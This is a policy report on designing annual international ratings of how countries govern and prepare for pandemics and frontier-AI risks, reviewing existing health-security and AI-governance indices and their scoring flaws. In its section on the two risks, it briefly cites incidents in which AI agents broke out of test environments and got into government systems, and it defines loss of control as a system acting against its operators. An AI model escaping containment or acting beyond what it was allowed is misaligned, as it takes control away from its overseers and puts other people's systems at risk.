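# Annual international ratings of how well countries govern and prepare for biological and AI risks

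## What a national risk rating is and what exists today

A national risk rating is a published score, tier or grade that shows how well a country handles a particular danger, measured against a standard. One proposal would rate countries on both biological events, such as pandemics, and failures or abuses of the most capable AI systems. Every year an international body would score each country on how well it governs the two risks and how ready it is to respond when something goes wrong. The body would publish the scores, each with a plan for closing the gaps.

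Parts of this have a precedent in public health. The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), an independent assessment of 195 countries, first appeared in 2019. The GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* gave similar advice, calling for regular measurement of every country, publication at least once every two years, and new financing to fill the gaps. A second global edition followed in 2021, but a third has not, and the GHS Index website still sends readers who want worldwide scores to the 2021 edition. Even a two-year cycle has been hard to keep up, which is a reason for some caution about an annual one.

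### The two risks

Biological risk is the chance of serious harm from a disease-causing organism or a toxin. The cause can be natural, as when a virus passes from animals to people, accidental, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory, or deliberate, as in an attack. The origin matters much more for prevention than for response. Wildlife monitoring helps prevent natural outbreaks and laboratory rules help prevent accidents, but hospitals treat patients in much the same way whatever the origin. The most severe events could damage civilisation's long-term prospects. The GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19* describes 21 measures within the index that bear on such events, and warns that advanced biotechnology without strong norms raises the odds of humans causing one.

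Frontier AI means the most capable AI models, and the agents and other systems built on them. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.) The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term without a threshold for size or computing power, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. The risks fall roughly into misuse, where a person uses a capable system for fraud, hacking or more serious harm; accidents, where a system fails though nobody meant harm; and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Some cases fit more than one category. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government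 systems, which were accidents from the developer's side but also small losses of control.

### Governance, preparedness and the units of measurement

Governance means the laws, institutions, standards and oversight a country uses to keep a risk from arising, such as licensing laboratories that handle dangerous viruses or requiring AI companies to test a model before release. Preparedness means the capacity to detect, respond to and recover from an event once prevention has failed. It includes spare hospital beds and a team that can quickly take a compromised AI system offline.

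This distinction is common in the study of biological threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of AI and biotechnology in the United States, puts AI safeguards, control of biological data and the screening of DNA orders under prevention, and covers detection, response and resilience in their own chapters.

A country can be good at governing a risk but poor at preparing for it, or the reverse, and a single score hides this. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, about two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents. The two also require different evidence, since a researcher can read a country's laws from abroad, but only an exercise or a real emergency shows whether its response team turns up. They also benefit different people.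 Spare hospital beds mostly serve those who live nearby, while much of the benefit of a well-run laboratory inspectorate goes to people in other countries.

Some measures involve both governance and preparedness. The main example is incident reporting, which combines a legal duty to report (governance) with an office that receives the reports and acts on them (preparedness). Raters need a rule for such cases, or they will count the same fact twice.

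The smallest unit of a rating is the indicator, one measured fact about a country, such as whether a law requires companies to report incidents. Indicators can be fine-grained. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a catalogue of legal provisions, records who performs a risk assessment, whether this happens before or after deployment, and whether an authority must see the result, any of which could serve as an indicator.

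A composite index is a score made by putting many indicators on one scale and combining them. The 2021 GHS Index is a large example, with 171 questions grouped under 37 indicators and six categories, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that co-founded it.

A rating also differs from a ranking, which orders countries against each other. A country can climb a ranking because others got worse, and one must come last even if all are well prepared. The World Internet Conference gives tiers on each indicator and asks readers not to treat the result as a ranking. In July 2026, however, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai ranked countries on its own AI governance index, with the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

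### Who assesses countries already

There are three basic ways to find out how a country is doing. The first is to have the government report on itself. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding World Health Organization (WHO) rules on core public health capacities, governments score their own capacities each year in the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR). An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *metrics of disease preparedness*, points out that self-scoring gives a country an incentive to score itself too generously. The second is review by outside experts. In a voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a country scores itself and outside experts then check the scores on site. The third is desk research from public sources, which a team of more than 80 researchers uses to gather the data for the GHS Index.

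Health assessments have used all three methods for years. AI assessments are newer and differ more in what they assess. A consortium of research institutions in China produces the AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE) Index, which grew from 14 countries to 40 between its 2024 and *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) editions. The Global Centre on AI Governance issues the Global Index on Responsible AI, which starts from human rights. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) distinguish this index from older ones that mostly track how much AI a country has or how ready it is to use it, such as the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights.

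The newest health assessment is the Africa Health Security Index (AHS Index), a version of the GHS Index revised for Africa. NTI and its partners describe it in *The Africa Health Security Index* (GHS Index, 2026).

| Assessment | Issuer | Countries | How often | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Governments, reporting to WHO | 194 | Every year | Public health capacities under the IHR |
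| JEE | WHO, with visiting experts | Those that volunteer | When a country asks | Capacities to prevent, detect and respond to health threats |
| GHS Index | NTI and Johns Hopkins University, with Economist Impact | 195 | 2019 and 2021 | Capacity to prevent, detect and respond to biological events |
| AHS Index | NTI, Brown University, Economist Enterprise and Science for Africa Foundation | 54 | First edition in 2026 | The same, with a revised framework |
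| WIC readiness assessment | World Internet Conference | 24 | First of a planned annual series, 2026 | Readiness to address frontier AI risks |
| AGILE Index | Consortium of Chinese research institutions | 40 | 2024 and 2025 | AI governance, on 43 indicators |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Centre on AI Governance | Worldwide | Second edition in 2026 | AI governance from a human rights standpoint |
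| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 195 | Every year | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services |

The World Internet Conference is less well known than most of the other issuers. According to China Daily (2025), it has been an international organisation since July 2022, has its headquarters in Beijing, and was initiated by a group that includes the mobile industry association GSMA.

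In the titles of AI indices, "readiness" and "preparedness" often mean readiness to profit from the technology. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, covers a country's digital networks, the skills of its workers and its labour policies, how innovative and open its economy is, and its rules and ethical standards. Its 2023 scores were about 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review that reproduces these scores, treats them as a measure of preparedness for adopting AI. A country could probably score well with no plan for an AI emergency. The United Nations Development Programme also focuses on adoption. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments that the agency completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more underway.

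*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares these indices and concludes that they often misrepresent countries' capabilities by giving credit for formal strategies and patents. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* similarly notes that some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement. A risk rating would have the same flaw if its indicators measured only whether a document exists.

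As of December 2026, no known assessment rates countries on both biological and AI risk every year. SPAR is annual but covers only health, and the World Internet Conference plans an annual series but has no indicators for biology. NTI works on both subjects, but it runs its forum on AI and biology separately from its health security index. *metrics of disease preparedness* mentions two broader tools for crises in general: the European Commission's INFORM Risk Index, for humanitarian crises and disasters, and the World Bank's Crisis Preparedness Gap Analysis, for poorer countries.

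The nearest thing to a joint assessment is probably the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a method for gauging a society's resilience to harm from advanced AI. Its worked example is Australia, with one column for chemical and biological risks and another for cyber risks. The entries come largely from existing sources and include GHS Index scores, hospital beds (2.5 per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) and Australia's place in the top tier of a United Nations agency's cybersecurity index. This suggests that an assessor can assemble much of the evidence without collecting new data. But the example is an illustration for one rich, well-documented country, and the framework focuses on harm connected with AI rather than on natural pandemics.

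### Why rate the two risks together

The best argument for rating biological and AI risks together is that one country's weakness in either area endangers others. Without a strong response, an outbreak can spread fast, kill millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, according to NTI's *advancing global health security*. AI incidents spread differently, because the same system runs in many countries at once and an attacker can work from anywhere. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, arguing that the lessons of a serious incident should not stay in one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

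Biological and AI risks also create the same economic problem. A government that leaves a laboratory unsupervised suffers only part of the harm if a virus gets out. A government that lets a company post a dangerous model for free download is in a similar position, because anyone abroad can copy the model and nobody can recall it. Left to themselves, such governments will tend to spend too little on prevention, and their neighbours can't easily see how exposed they are. A public rating would give the neighbours that information, but it is much less certain that it would change the spending.

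The argument for rating countries every year is that the risks change quickly. NTI's *Global Health Security Index* says biological risk is rising partly because technical advances make it easier, cheaper and faster to engineer pathogens. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee judges that the most capable AI models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The latest worldwide GHS scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. But some of what a rating covers changes more slowly. The average African score rose by 9.1 points out of 100 between 2021 and 2026, or less than two points a year. At that rate, a yearly update on health systems may show little beyond noise, so the case for annual scoring is much stronger for AI rules.

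A joint rating might also steady governments' shifting attention. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people across 155 countries for its 2026 Global Risk Report. Concern about AI had risen sharply, while the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more than that of any other risk, even though pathogens had not become less dangerous. If the two scores came out on the same day, a government questioned about its AI record would also have to answer for its laboratories.

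The AHS Index and the World Internet Conference assessment both cover exercises, arrangements with other countries and communication with the public, so one team could put many of its questions to a government in a single round. This overlap supports having one publisher and one timetable, but it doesn't require adding the two results together.

Biological and AI risks differ most in where they arise. Every country has pathogens, hospitals and travellers, but few have a company that builds frontier AI. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, observes that a few companies control much of the computing power, capital and expertise, and that governments risk depending on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. A question about inspecting a developer's training runs is relevant to the United States or China but has little relevance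 to Malawi.

Countries that do not build frontier models can still be rated on AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a UN scientific panel noted in November 2026 that these countries can use existing systems or adapt openly available models to local needs, and it wanted effective guardrails before and during the deployment of frontier models. For most of the world, then, the AI half of a rating would cover how countries use systems built by others and what happens when those systems fail.

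AI also has no legal counterpart with the reach of the IHR, which oblige states to build health capacities and report on them. Komaitis recounts that in September 2026 more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, made a non-binding call for mandatory testing of frontier models, incident reporting and work towards a new international institution. Health raters can also compare their scores with what happened in many real epidemics. Raters of AI risk would start with far fewer events, because serious AI incidents are recent and only about a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference assessment have stable arrangements for reporting them.

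## What to measure for biological risk

The GHS Index and its 2026 African edition, the AHS Index, probably contain the most detailed public list of indicators for biological risk. The list grew from 140 questions in 2019 to 171 in 2021 and 190 in 2026. The 190 questions form 98 subindicators, which form 38 indicators in six categories. The categories count equally towards an overall score from 0 to 100. The only indicator added since 2021 covers adaptation to climate change and to the spread of diseases by insects and other carriers.

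### The six categories

The table gives one question from each category, with the average score of the 54 African countries.

| Category | What it covers | One of its questions | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Drug resistance, animal diseases, laboratory safety and security, dual-use research, vaccination, climate | Does the country have an up-to-date record of the facilities that hold especially dangerous pathogens? | 21.9 | 31.1 |
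| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, surveillance, contact tracing, epidemiologists | Is there at least one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people? | 26.2 | 46.2 |
| Rapid response | Plans, exercises, emergency operations, communication with the public | Has the country activated its response plan or held a national exercise in the past year? | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Health system | Staff, beds, supplies, access to care, approval of new medicines | Does the country review its emergency stockpile every year? | 24.3 | 37.5 |
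| Commitments and financing | Treaties, agreements with neighbours, outside reviews, funding | Has the government put national money into epidemic preparedness in the past three years? | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Risk environment | Political stability, social resilience, infrastructure, public health weaknesses | What share of health facilities have no electricity? | 43.1 | 41.4 |

Some of these questions measure real capacity much more directly than others. The epidemiologist question is based on a count of people, and the share of African countries that meet the threshold rose from 28% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. On the stockpile question, a country gets the point if somebody checks the stockpile each year, whatever the check finds. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) explains that the question would ideally test whether the stockpile is big enough, but there is no international norm for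 "enough" and governments publish little about what they hold.

The funding question has no minimum amount. According to the GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), one country showed a new commitment of only a few hundred US dollars. Even so, the share of African countries that met the requirement fell from 61% to 41% between 2021 and 2026. Part of the fall may come from how governments report spending, since they often include preparedness money in budgets for vaccination or disaster management.

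The exercise question reflects NTI's 2019 principle that an untested capacity doesn't count for much. In the first edition, published that year, 85% of countries showed no sign of having completed a biological exercise with WHO in the previous year. But a country gets full credit for either an exercise or a real activation of its plan, so one with frequent outbreaks can earn the point without holding an exercise.

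The risk environment differs from the other five categories because a health ministry can do little about most of it. It includes armed conflict, literacy and the orderly transfer of power. These measure how exposed a country is more than how well it governs or prepares. The risk environment was also the only category in which the African average fell.

### What the scores show

The overall African average rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026, and 52 of the 54 countries gained at least one point. The two-page summary of *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* puts South Africa highest, at 62.8, and Equatorial Guinea lowest, at 21.4.

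The Brown University Pandemic Center's launch statement, *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), describes the continent as nearly 30% more prepared than five years earlier, which is the 9.1-point gain divided by the 2021 score. But the GHS Index's *Methodology* (2026) cautions that a score of 0 doesn't mean a country has no capacity. Without a true zero, a percentage increase has no clear meaning, so the gain in points is the safer figure.

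The worldwide average was 40.2 in 2019 and 38.9 in 2021. The second edition had more questions and different weights, so this small drop is weak evidence that the world became less prepared. Rich countries had large gaps in preparedness too, with the 60 high-income countries averaging only 51.9 in 2019. Africa's 41.5 can't be compared directly with the older world averages because the team rescaled the African scores against 54 countries instead of 195.

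### Biosecurity, biosafety and dual-use research

Only 16 of the 190 questions deal with the laboratories and research most likely to lead to a deliberate or accidental catastrophe. They fall under three indicators in the prevention category.

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous pathogens away from people who would steal or misuse them. It has nine questions, five of them about systems across the whole government:

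- whether the country has a record, less than five years old, of the facilities that hold especially dangerous pathogens and of what they hold;
- whether it has rules on matters such as physical containment and the reporting of failures;
- whether an agency enforces those rules;
- whether the country has moved its dangerous pathogens into as few facilities as possible;
- whether its laboratories can test for anthrax or Ebola by detecting genetic material, so that nobody has to grow the live organism.

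The other four biosecurity questions cover mandatory training, staff vetting, rules for transporting infectious material, and controls on sending pathogens across borders, including checks on who will use them.

Biosafety means protecting laboratory workers and the public from accidental exposure or release. The three questions on biosafety cover legislation, an enforcing agency and mandatory training.

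Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life science research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm, such as work on how a virus becomes more transmissible. The four questions on this topic are whether the government has assessed what such research is under way, whether a law requires oversight, whether an agency is responsible, and whether sellers of synthetic DNA must screen orders.

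The GHS Index's *Preparedness in Africa* (2026) gives African countries very low average scores of 14.9 for biosecurity, 18.2 for biosafety and 1.9 for dual-use research. Ten countries have laws or regulations on biosafety, and 14 have them on biosecurity. Eight keep a record of where dangerous pathogens are, up from one in 2021. More countries now train laboratory staff (26 in biosafety and 21 in biosecurity), but none of the publicly reported programmes is compulsory for everyone who works with dangerous pathogens.

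Africa's average dual-use score comes entirely from six countries (Djibouti, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Seychelles and Uganda) that have an agency responsible for overseeing dual-use research. None of them has a law that requires oversight. Having an agency earns credit on one of three questions in a subindicator that makes up half of the dual-use score, so it is worth about 16.7 points. Six countries with 16.7 points each, averaged over 54 countries, give 1.85, exactly the published average, so no African country earned anything on the other three dual-use questions.

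Weak oversight matters more as laboratories multiply. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of African countries with a national laboratory under external quality review rose from 58% to 76%, and the share with a nationwide system for transporting specimens rose from 19% to 56%. The Brown University Pandemic Center warns that this growth is outpacing safety and security oversight. Global BioLabs (2023), a project that tracks the laboratories with the strictest containment, found a construction boom worldwide and was most concerned about places where oversight is weak. About three-quarters of the operating laboratories at the highest containment level are in cities.

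These low scores may overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers use only public sources and some governments treat their biosecurity rules as sensitive and don't publish them. But secrecy can't easily explain the gaps in rules on dual-use research, since a government has little reason to hide a law from the scientists who must obey it.

The three indicators together make up only about 7% of the overall score, so a country with zero on all of them could still score almost 93 out of 100. A rating meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe should therefore publish the results for these indicators separately.

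### How one question works

For example, the researchers score staff vetting from 0 to 3. A country gets one point for each of three checks that its regulations or licensing conditions require for people with access to especially dangerous pathogens: drug testing, background checks, and psychological or mental fitness checks. In 2019, 92% of countries showed no evidence of requiring security checks on such staff.

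The scale is easy to apply, and two researchers with the same documents should usually give the same score. But it treats the three checks as equally valuable, which is doubtful. A background check seems much more relevant to theft than a drug test does, and a country whose privacy law rules out routine drug testing can't score above 2.

The GHS Index's *South Africa* (2026), which explains each of the country's scores, notes that the national laboratory service tells job applicants it will check their criminal and financial records. The country still scores zero on this question because the researchers found no regulation or licensing condition that ties such checks to dangerous pathogens. This standard of evidence is strict but defensible, because an employer can drop its hiring policy at any time and the policy doesn't bind other laboratories.

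### South Africa's rise from 6 to 54

South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 in 2021 to 54 in 2026. *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* presents this as an example of what political will and clear policy priorities can do, but the scoring notes only partly support that.

The biosecurity score is the average of five subindicators. In 2026 South Africa scored 70 for government-wide systems, 0 for training, 0 for vetting, 100 for transport rules and 100 for controls on cross-border transfers, which averages to 54. Transport and cross-border transfers have one yes-or-no question each, and a yes to either adds 20 points to the biosecurity score. South Africa's earlier score was 6, so it can't have had a yes to either question then. The two questions must therefore account for 40 of the 48 points it gained.

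Yet the laws behind those 40 points are old. For transport, the notes cite road regulations from 2001, along with aviation and shipping rules. For cross-border transfers, they cite a 1993 law on weapons of mass destruction and regulations from 2012 and 2015. So most of the rise seems to come from researchers finding, or accepting, laws that were already in force in 2021.

South Africa tightened its rules in March 2022 with regulations that sort microbes into four risk groups and make it illegal to handle the three riskiest groups in a facility that doesn't meet set requirements. This is arguably the most important change of the period, but it counts directly toward only one of the five questions on government-wide systems, so it adds just 4 points. The country still has no single record of where its dangerous pathogens are. Its health, agriculture and trade departments each keep their own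 lists.

Given this case, a new rating should explain whether a jump in a country's score reflects a change in the country or in the evidence. It should also weight questions by the danger they address, since a published transport rule currently counts five times as much as an inventory of dangerous pathogens.

### Indicators for catastrophic events

A country could handle measles and cholera well and still be unready for an engineered virus that spreads quickly through the air. The GHS Index therefore includes 21 measures on catastrophic events. They are subindicators of the ordinary index, so they need no extra research.

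In 2019, three-quarters of countries scored low on biosecurity, oversight of dual-use research, emergency response operations, links between public health and security authorities, and the dispensing of medical countermeasures such as vaccines and treatments. These areas are worth including because, for example, police and epidemiologists have to investigate an attack together, and vaccines help only if they can reach people quickly. In 2021, according to the GHS Index, the world averaged 29.6 on the 21 subindicators, more than nine points below its overall average.

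The African results for 2026 look similar. The averages are 14.9 for biosecurity, 1.9 for dual-use research, 38.9 for emergency operations, 14.8 for links with security authorities and 20.7 for deploying countermeasures and personnel. Those five figures average about 18, less than half the overall African score. African countries score much higher for testing and approving countermeasures (56.5) than for deploying them.

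Nobody can check these indicators against a real event of this kind, because none has happened. Experts choose them by judging what would matter, so a high score would be only modestly reassuring.

### What the WHO assessments cover

The two WHO assessments, the JEE and SPAR, cover many of the same topics with far fewer indicators. The third edition of the JEE (2022) has 56 indicators in 19 technical areas, and the second edition of SPAR (2021) has 35 in 15 areas. Both use a scale from 1 to 5.

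They share 15 areas: legislation, financing, coordination, laboratories, surveillance, workforce, emergency management, health services, infection control, communication with the public, border health, animal diseases, food safety, chemical events and radiation emergencies. The last two have no counterpart among the GHS indicators and are included because the IHR apply to every kind of public health hazard. The JEE adds drug resistance, vaccination, links between health and security authorities, and biosafety and biosecurity.

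SPAR and the JEE both give little space to laboratory risks. SPAR has one laboratory indicator that covers both biosafety and biosecurity. The JEE has two, one for the national system and one for training. Neither has a separate indicator for vetting staff, overseeing dual-use research or screening DNA orders. The JEE's visiting experts can still raise these subjects. The 2017 JEE of South Africa, for instance, found that the country had not assessed its dual-use research. But a remark in a report's text doesn't provide a score that can be compared across years or countries.

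WHO's tools also mostly leave out the wider conditions that the GHS Index puts under "risk environment", such as armed conflict or unreliable electricity. That is reasonable for tools that check whether governments meet their IHR obligations. Their thin coverage of laboratories is more serious, because SPAR is the only one of these assessments that appears every year, and a government's SPAR scores could improve for a decade without showing whether it knows where its most dangerous pathogens are.

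### A short set for every year

An annual rating doesn't need all 190 questions. Literacy and the number of doctors change slowly, and other organisations already publish the figures. Some other questions no longer distinguish between countries. For example, 52 of the 54 African countries now have an emergency operations centre, but the low average score for emergency operations suggests that many of these centres fall short in other ways.

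SPAR already covers laboratories, surveillance and staffing every year, although governments score themselves. A short set of indicators could therefore focus on what SPAR misses and on what a government can fix, or let lapse, within a year or two. About a dozen would probably be enough.

| Indicator | Most recent result | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Current record of facilities holding dangerous pathogens | 8 of 54 African countries | Inspectors can't protect sites they don't know about |
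| Biosafety and biosecurity laws, with an agency that enforces them | 10 countries have biosafety laws, 14 biosecurity laws | Most other laboratory controls depend on them |
| Compulsory, standardised training for staff | No African country | Cheap, and possible within a year |
| Vetting of staff, scored 0 to 3 | 92% of countries worldwide had no evidence of it in 2019 | Addresses theft and misuse by insiders |
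| Law and agency for dual-use research | 6 African countries have an agency, none a law | Very weak, and missing from SPAR |
| Yearly declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention | 34 of 54 in the past three years | Already an annual duty |
| Exercise or real activation in the past year, with published lessons | African average of 22.9 for exercises | Tests whether plans work |
| Arrangements between health and security authorities | African average of 14.8 | Essential after a deliberate release |
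| Public plan for surges in medical supplies | 22% of African countries | Deployment lags behind development |
| Daily analysis of surveillance data | About 4 of 54 | Data that nobody reads gives no warning |
| National money for preparedness | 41% of African countries | Governments can cut it in any budget |
| Time taken to detect, report and respond to outbreaks | No comparable figures | Measures performance directly |

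Member states exchange the yearly declarations to build confidence that they have no weapons programme. Governments that make theirs public deserve extra credit. South Africa has submitted one every year since 2006 but restricts access, so the GHS researchers could not use its declarations as evidence.

The last indicator, how quickly a country detects, reports and responds to outbreaks, would be the hardest to collect and perhaps the most valuable. In 2021, public health researchers proposed a target known as 7-1-7: seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to complete the first steps of a response. Uganda already uses the target. The AHS Index can't measure response times because public sources rarely record them. A rating body would need dates from governments and some way to check them. Raters should mark a country without a recent outbreak as untested instead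 of giving it a zero.

The short set leaves out hospital capacity and most of the risk environment, which Economist Impact judged to have been extremely important during COVID-19. A full assessment every four or five years could cover both, and the annual rating could reuse those scores, labelled with their date, until the next one.

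## What to measure for AI risk

The indices that cover AI's dangers define danger in quite different ways, so a new rating can't use a ready-made list of indicators, as it largely can for biological risk.

### Readiness to use AI

By Levy Yeyati's description, neither the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adoption index nor the one from Oxford Insights measures whether anyone tests a powerful model before release or can switch off a system that fails.

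Levy Yeyati found that the two indices correlate very closely, at 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. But the Global Index on Responsible AI correlated only weakly with the other indices in the comparison, and its correlation with Stanford University's index of AI research and industry was negative, at −0.44. These figures may be unreliable, because the notes to one of the paper's charts give a sample of 306 countries outside Latin America and the Caribbean, far more than exist.

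Individual countries also rank differently on AI safety than on AI adoption. The IMF puts France ahead of China, but Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) gives China 72.7 out of 100 and France 54.5. The same team's *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* places Denmark and Finland in the leading group for general governance and digital development, yet both are among the bottom seven of 40 countries on AI safety, with scores of about 20.

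An adoption score gives some indication of safety because rich countries tend to do better on both, but a rater who used it to measure safety would mostly be measuring wealth.

### The World Internet Conference assessment

The most detailed set of indicators for frontier AI is probably the readiness assessment that the World Internet Conference (WIC) published in November 2026. It covers 24 countries as of the end of August 2026, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are poorer.

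The framework has six dimensions, divided into 22 secondary indicators and then 130 tertiary ones. Each tertiary indicator is a fact that a researcher can record as yes or no.

| Dimension | Secondary indicators | Yes-or-no facts | One of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 4 | 29 | Does an authority have legal power to regulate AI? |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 4 | 22 | Have domestic institutions published red-team results for a specific model or system? |
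| Verification and compliance | 3 | 18 | Does an official channel for reporting AI incidents exist? |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 3 | 18 | Does an emergency plan cover AI? |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 4 | 23 | Do official documents limit what AI agents may do? |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 4 | 20 | Does the country have an agreement with another to share information on AI risks? |

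(Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

The facts most relevant to a serious AI event fall under four headings:

- Assessment before deployment. The researchers record whether the law requires certain systems to pass an outside or official assessment before use, and whether official guidance on testing exists.
- Incident reporting. They record whether companies or others have a legal duty to report incidents, whether the duty extends to near misses, and whether the authorities have published a record of handling a specific incident since 2024.
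- Power to suspend. They record whether arrangements exist to suspend, withdraw or roll back a system or hand control to a human, and whether an authority has actually suspended or restricted one since 2024.
- Exercises. They record whether the country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and whether it has joined one with other countries.

The researchers then place the country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D) on each of the 22 secondary indicators, but don't calculate a total. WIC describes a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

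The upper tiers often require evidence of action. On deployment controls, a country can reach tier A if it requires approval for high-risk systems, has a way to suspend them, and has suspended or restricted one since 2024. A country with no such case can't rise above B, however good its laws are. This sensibly addresses the complaint that AI indices give credit for strategy documents.

But it also means a country with nothing to suspend gets the same tier as one whose regulator ignored a dangerous system. Similarly, an exercise can help a country reach tier A for emergency response, but tier S requires a response to a real incident. For AI, as for outbreaks, it would be fairer to mark countries as untested if they have had nothing to suspend or no real incident to respond to.

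Only two of the 130 facts on the list mention frontier AI by name, and a country can satisfy both with rules on generative or high-risk systems in general. No fact covers whether developers must protect their models from theft, whether they must stop if a model reaches some level of dangerous capability, or whether the government knows where large training runs take place. WIC also leaves out military AI.

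Some facts count more than once. For example, membership of the main international committee on AI standards helps a country on both standards and international participation. This does little harm while WIC publishes no totals, but anyone who adds up the indicators would have to remove the overlap.

### What the 24 countries have in place

Most of the countries have rules and committees. Far fewer can show that they control how companies deploy AI or learn from incidents.

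| Arrangement | Share of countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks and issuing warnings | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review | Around 40% |
| Red-teaming and system-level evaluation | Fewer than 40% |
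| Rules for AI agents | Around a third |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting and sharing of incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |
| Deployment controls | About a fifth |

A quarter of the 24 countries is six and a fifth is about five, so one or two governments passing a law could change the order of neighbouring rows.

The gap between two-thirds for standards and one-fifth for deployment controls is large partly because the test for deployment controls is harder. A country can reach tier A on standards by adopting an international standard word for word, joining the international committee and publishing a work plan. It can reach tier A on deployment controls only if one of its authorities has stepped in against a real system.

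The result for incident reporting may overstate how well countries do. A government can reach tier S, the highest, without any rule on near misses if it has responded to incidents recorded in public databases, so the share of countries that collect reports of near misses could be well below a quarter. Many governments also seem to warn the public about AI risks without requiring anyone to tell the government what has gone wrong.

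WIC links five of these arrangements to catastrophic risk: safety research, red-teaming, deployment controls, independent verification and cross-border warnings. Fewer than half of the countries have stable arrangements for any of the five. The pattern is much the same for biological risk, where countries score lowest on the measures that matter most in an extreme event.

High-income countries are better prepared overall. The upper-middle-income and poorer groups are about equally prepared, but this is weak evidence about poor countries in general because the poorer group has only three countries, one of which is India. WIC also chose countries partly by how much public information was available, so a worldwide assessment would probably find lower readiness.

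### Four other indices

| Index | Producer | Countries | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index for AI Safety, February 2025 | Chinese research institutes, with Chinese public funding | 40, including China | Six pillars: incidents and cybersecurity, safety institutes, laws and frameworks, research, international participation, existential safety | United States 76.0, United Kingdom 74.6, China 72.7 |
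| AGILE Index, July 2025 | Largely the same institutes and funders | 40, including China | 43 indicators on AI development and on the setting, tools and effects of governance | China overtakes the United States for first place |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | Global Centre on AI Governance, South Africa, with mainly Canadian and British funding | 135 | 38 indicators based on human rights | World average of about 35 out of 100 |
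| OECD.AI Index, February 2026 | OECD | Its own members | 28 indicators of whether countries follow its AI recommendation | Large differences between countries, with no ranking intended |

The Global Index for AI Safety is the only one of the four with a separate pillar for existential safety, meaning protection against AI that threatens humanity's survival. Government planning carries 60% of the weight in that pillar, but the researchers found no government with a strategy, so no country earned those points. The other 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave to six AI companies in 2024. Those grades ranged from a D+ for Anthropic to an F for Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. In practice, only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had any evidence to score, because each was home to a graded company. A government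 could therefore gain points for the limited attention a company on its territory had given to existential safety.

The index also counts general cyber laws as AI safety laws. Under national laws, it lists an Anti-Cyber Crime Law for Saudi Arabia, which ranked 11th in the world according to Economy Middle East, and the general Cybersecurity Law for China. It lists no law for France or the Netherlands, although the European Union's AI Act was already in force. This treatment of EU law may also partly explain the low scores of Denmark and Finland. WIC, by contrast, leaves out general cybersecurity laws and counts EU law for member states.

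The main text of the index lists New Zealand among nine countries with both a safety law and a technical or policy framework. Its appendix lists no law for New Zealand but lists both for Singapore, which suggests a mix-up.

In both Chinese indices, a country with more recorded AI incidents gets a lower score. That makes some sense as a measure of exposure, but it would be a bad indicator of governance, because a country might lose points for publishing its incidents honestly.

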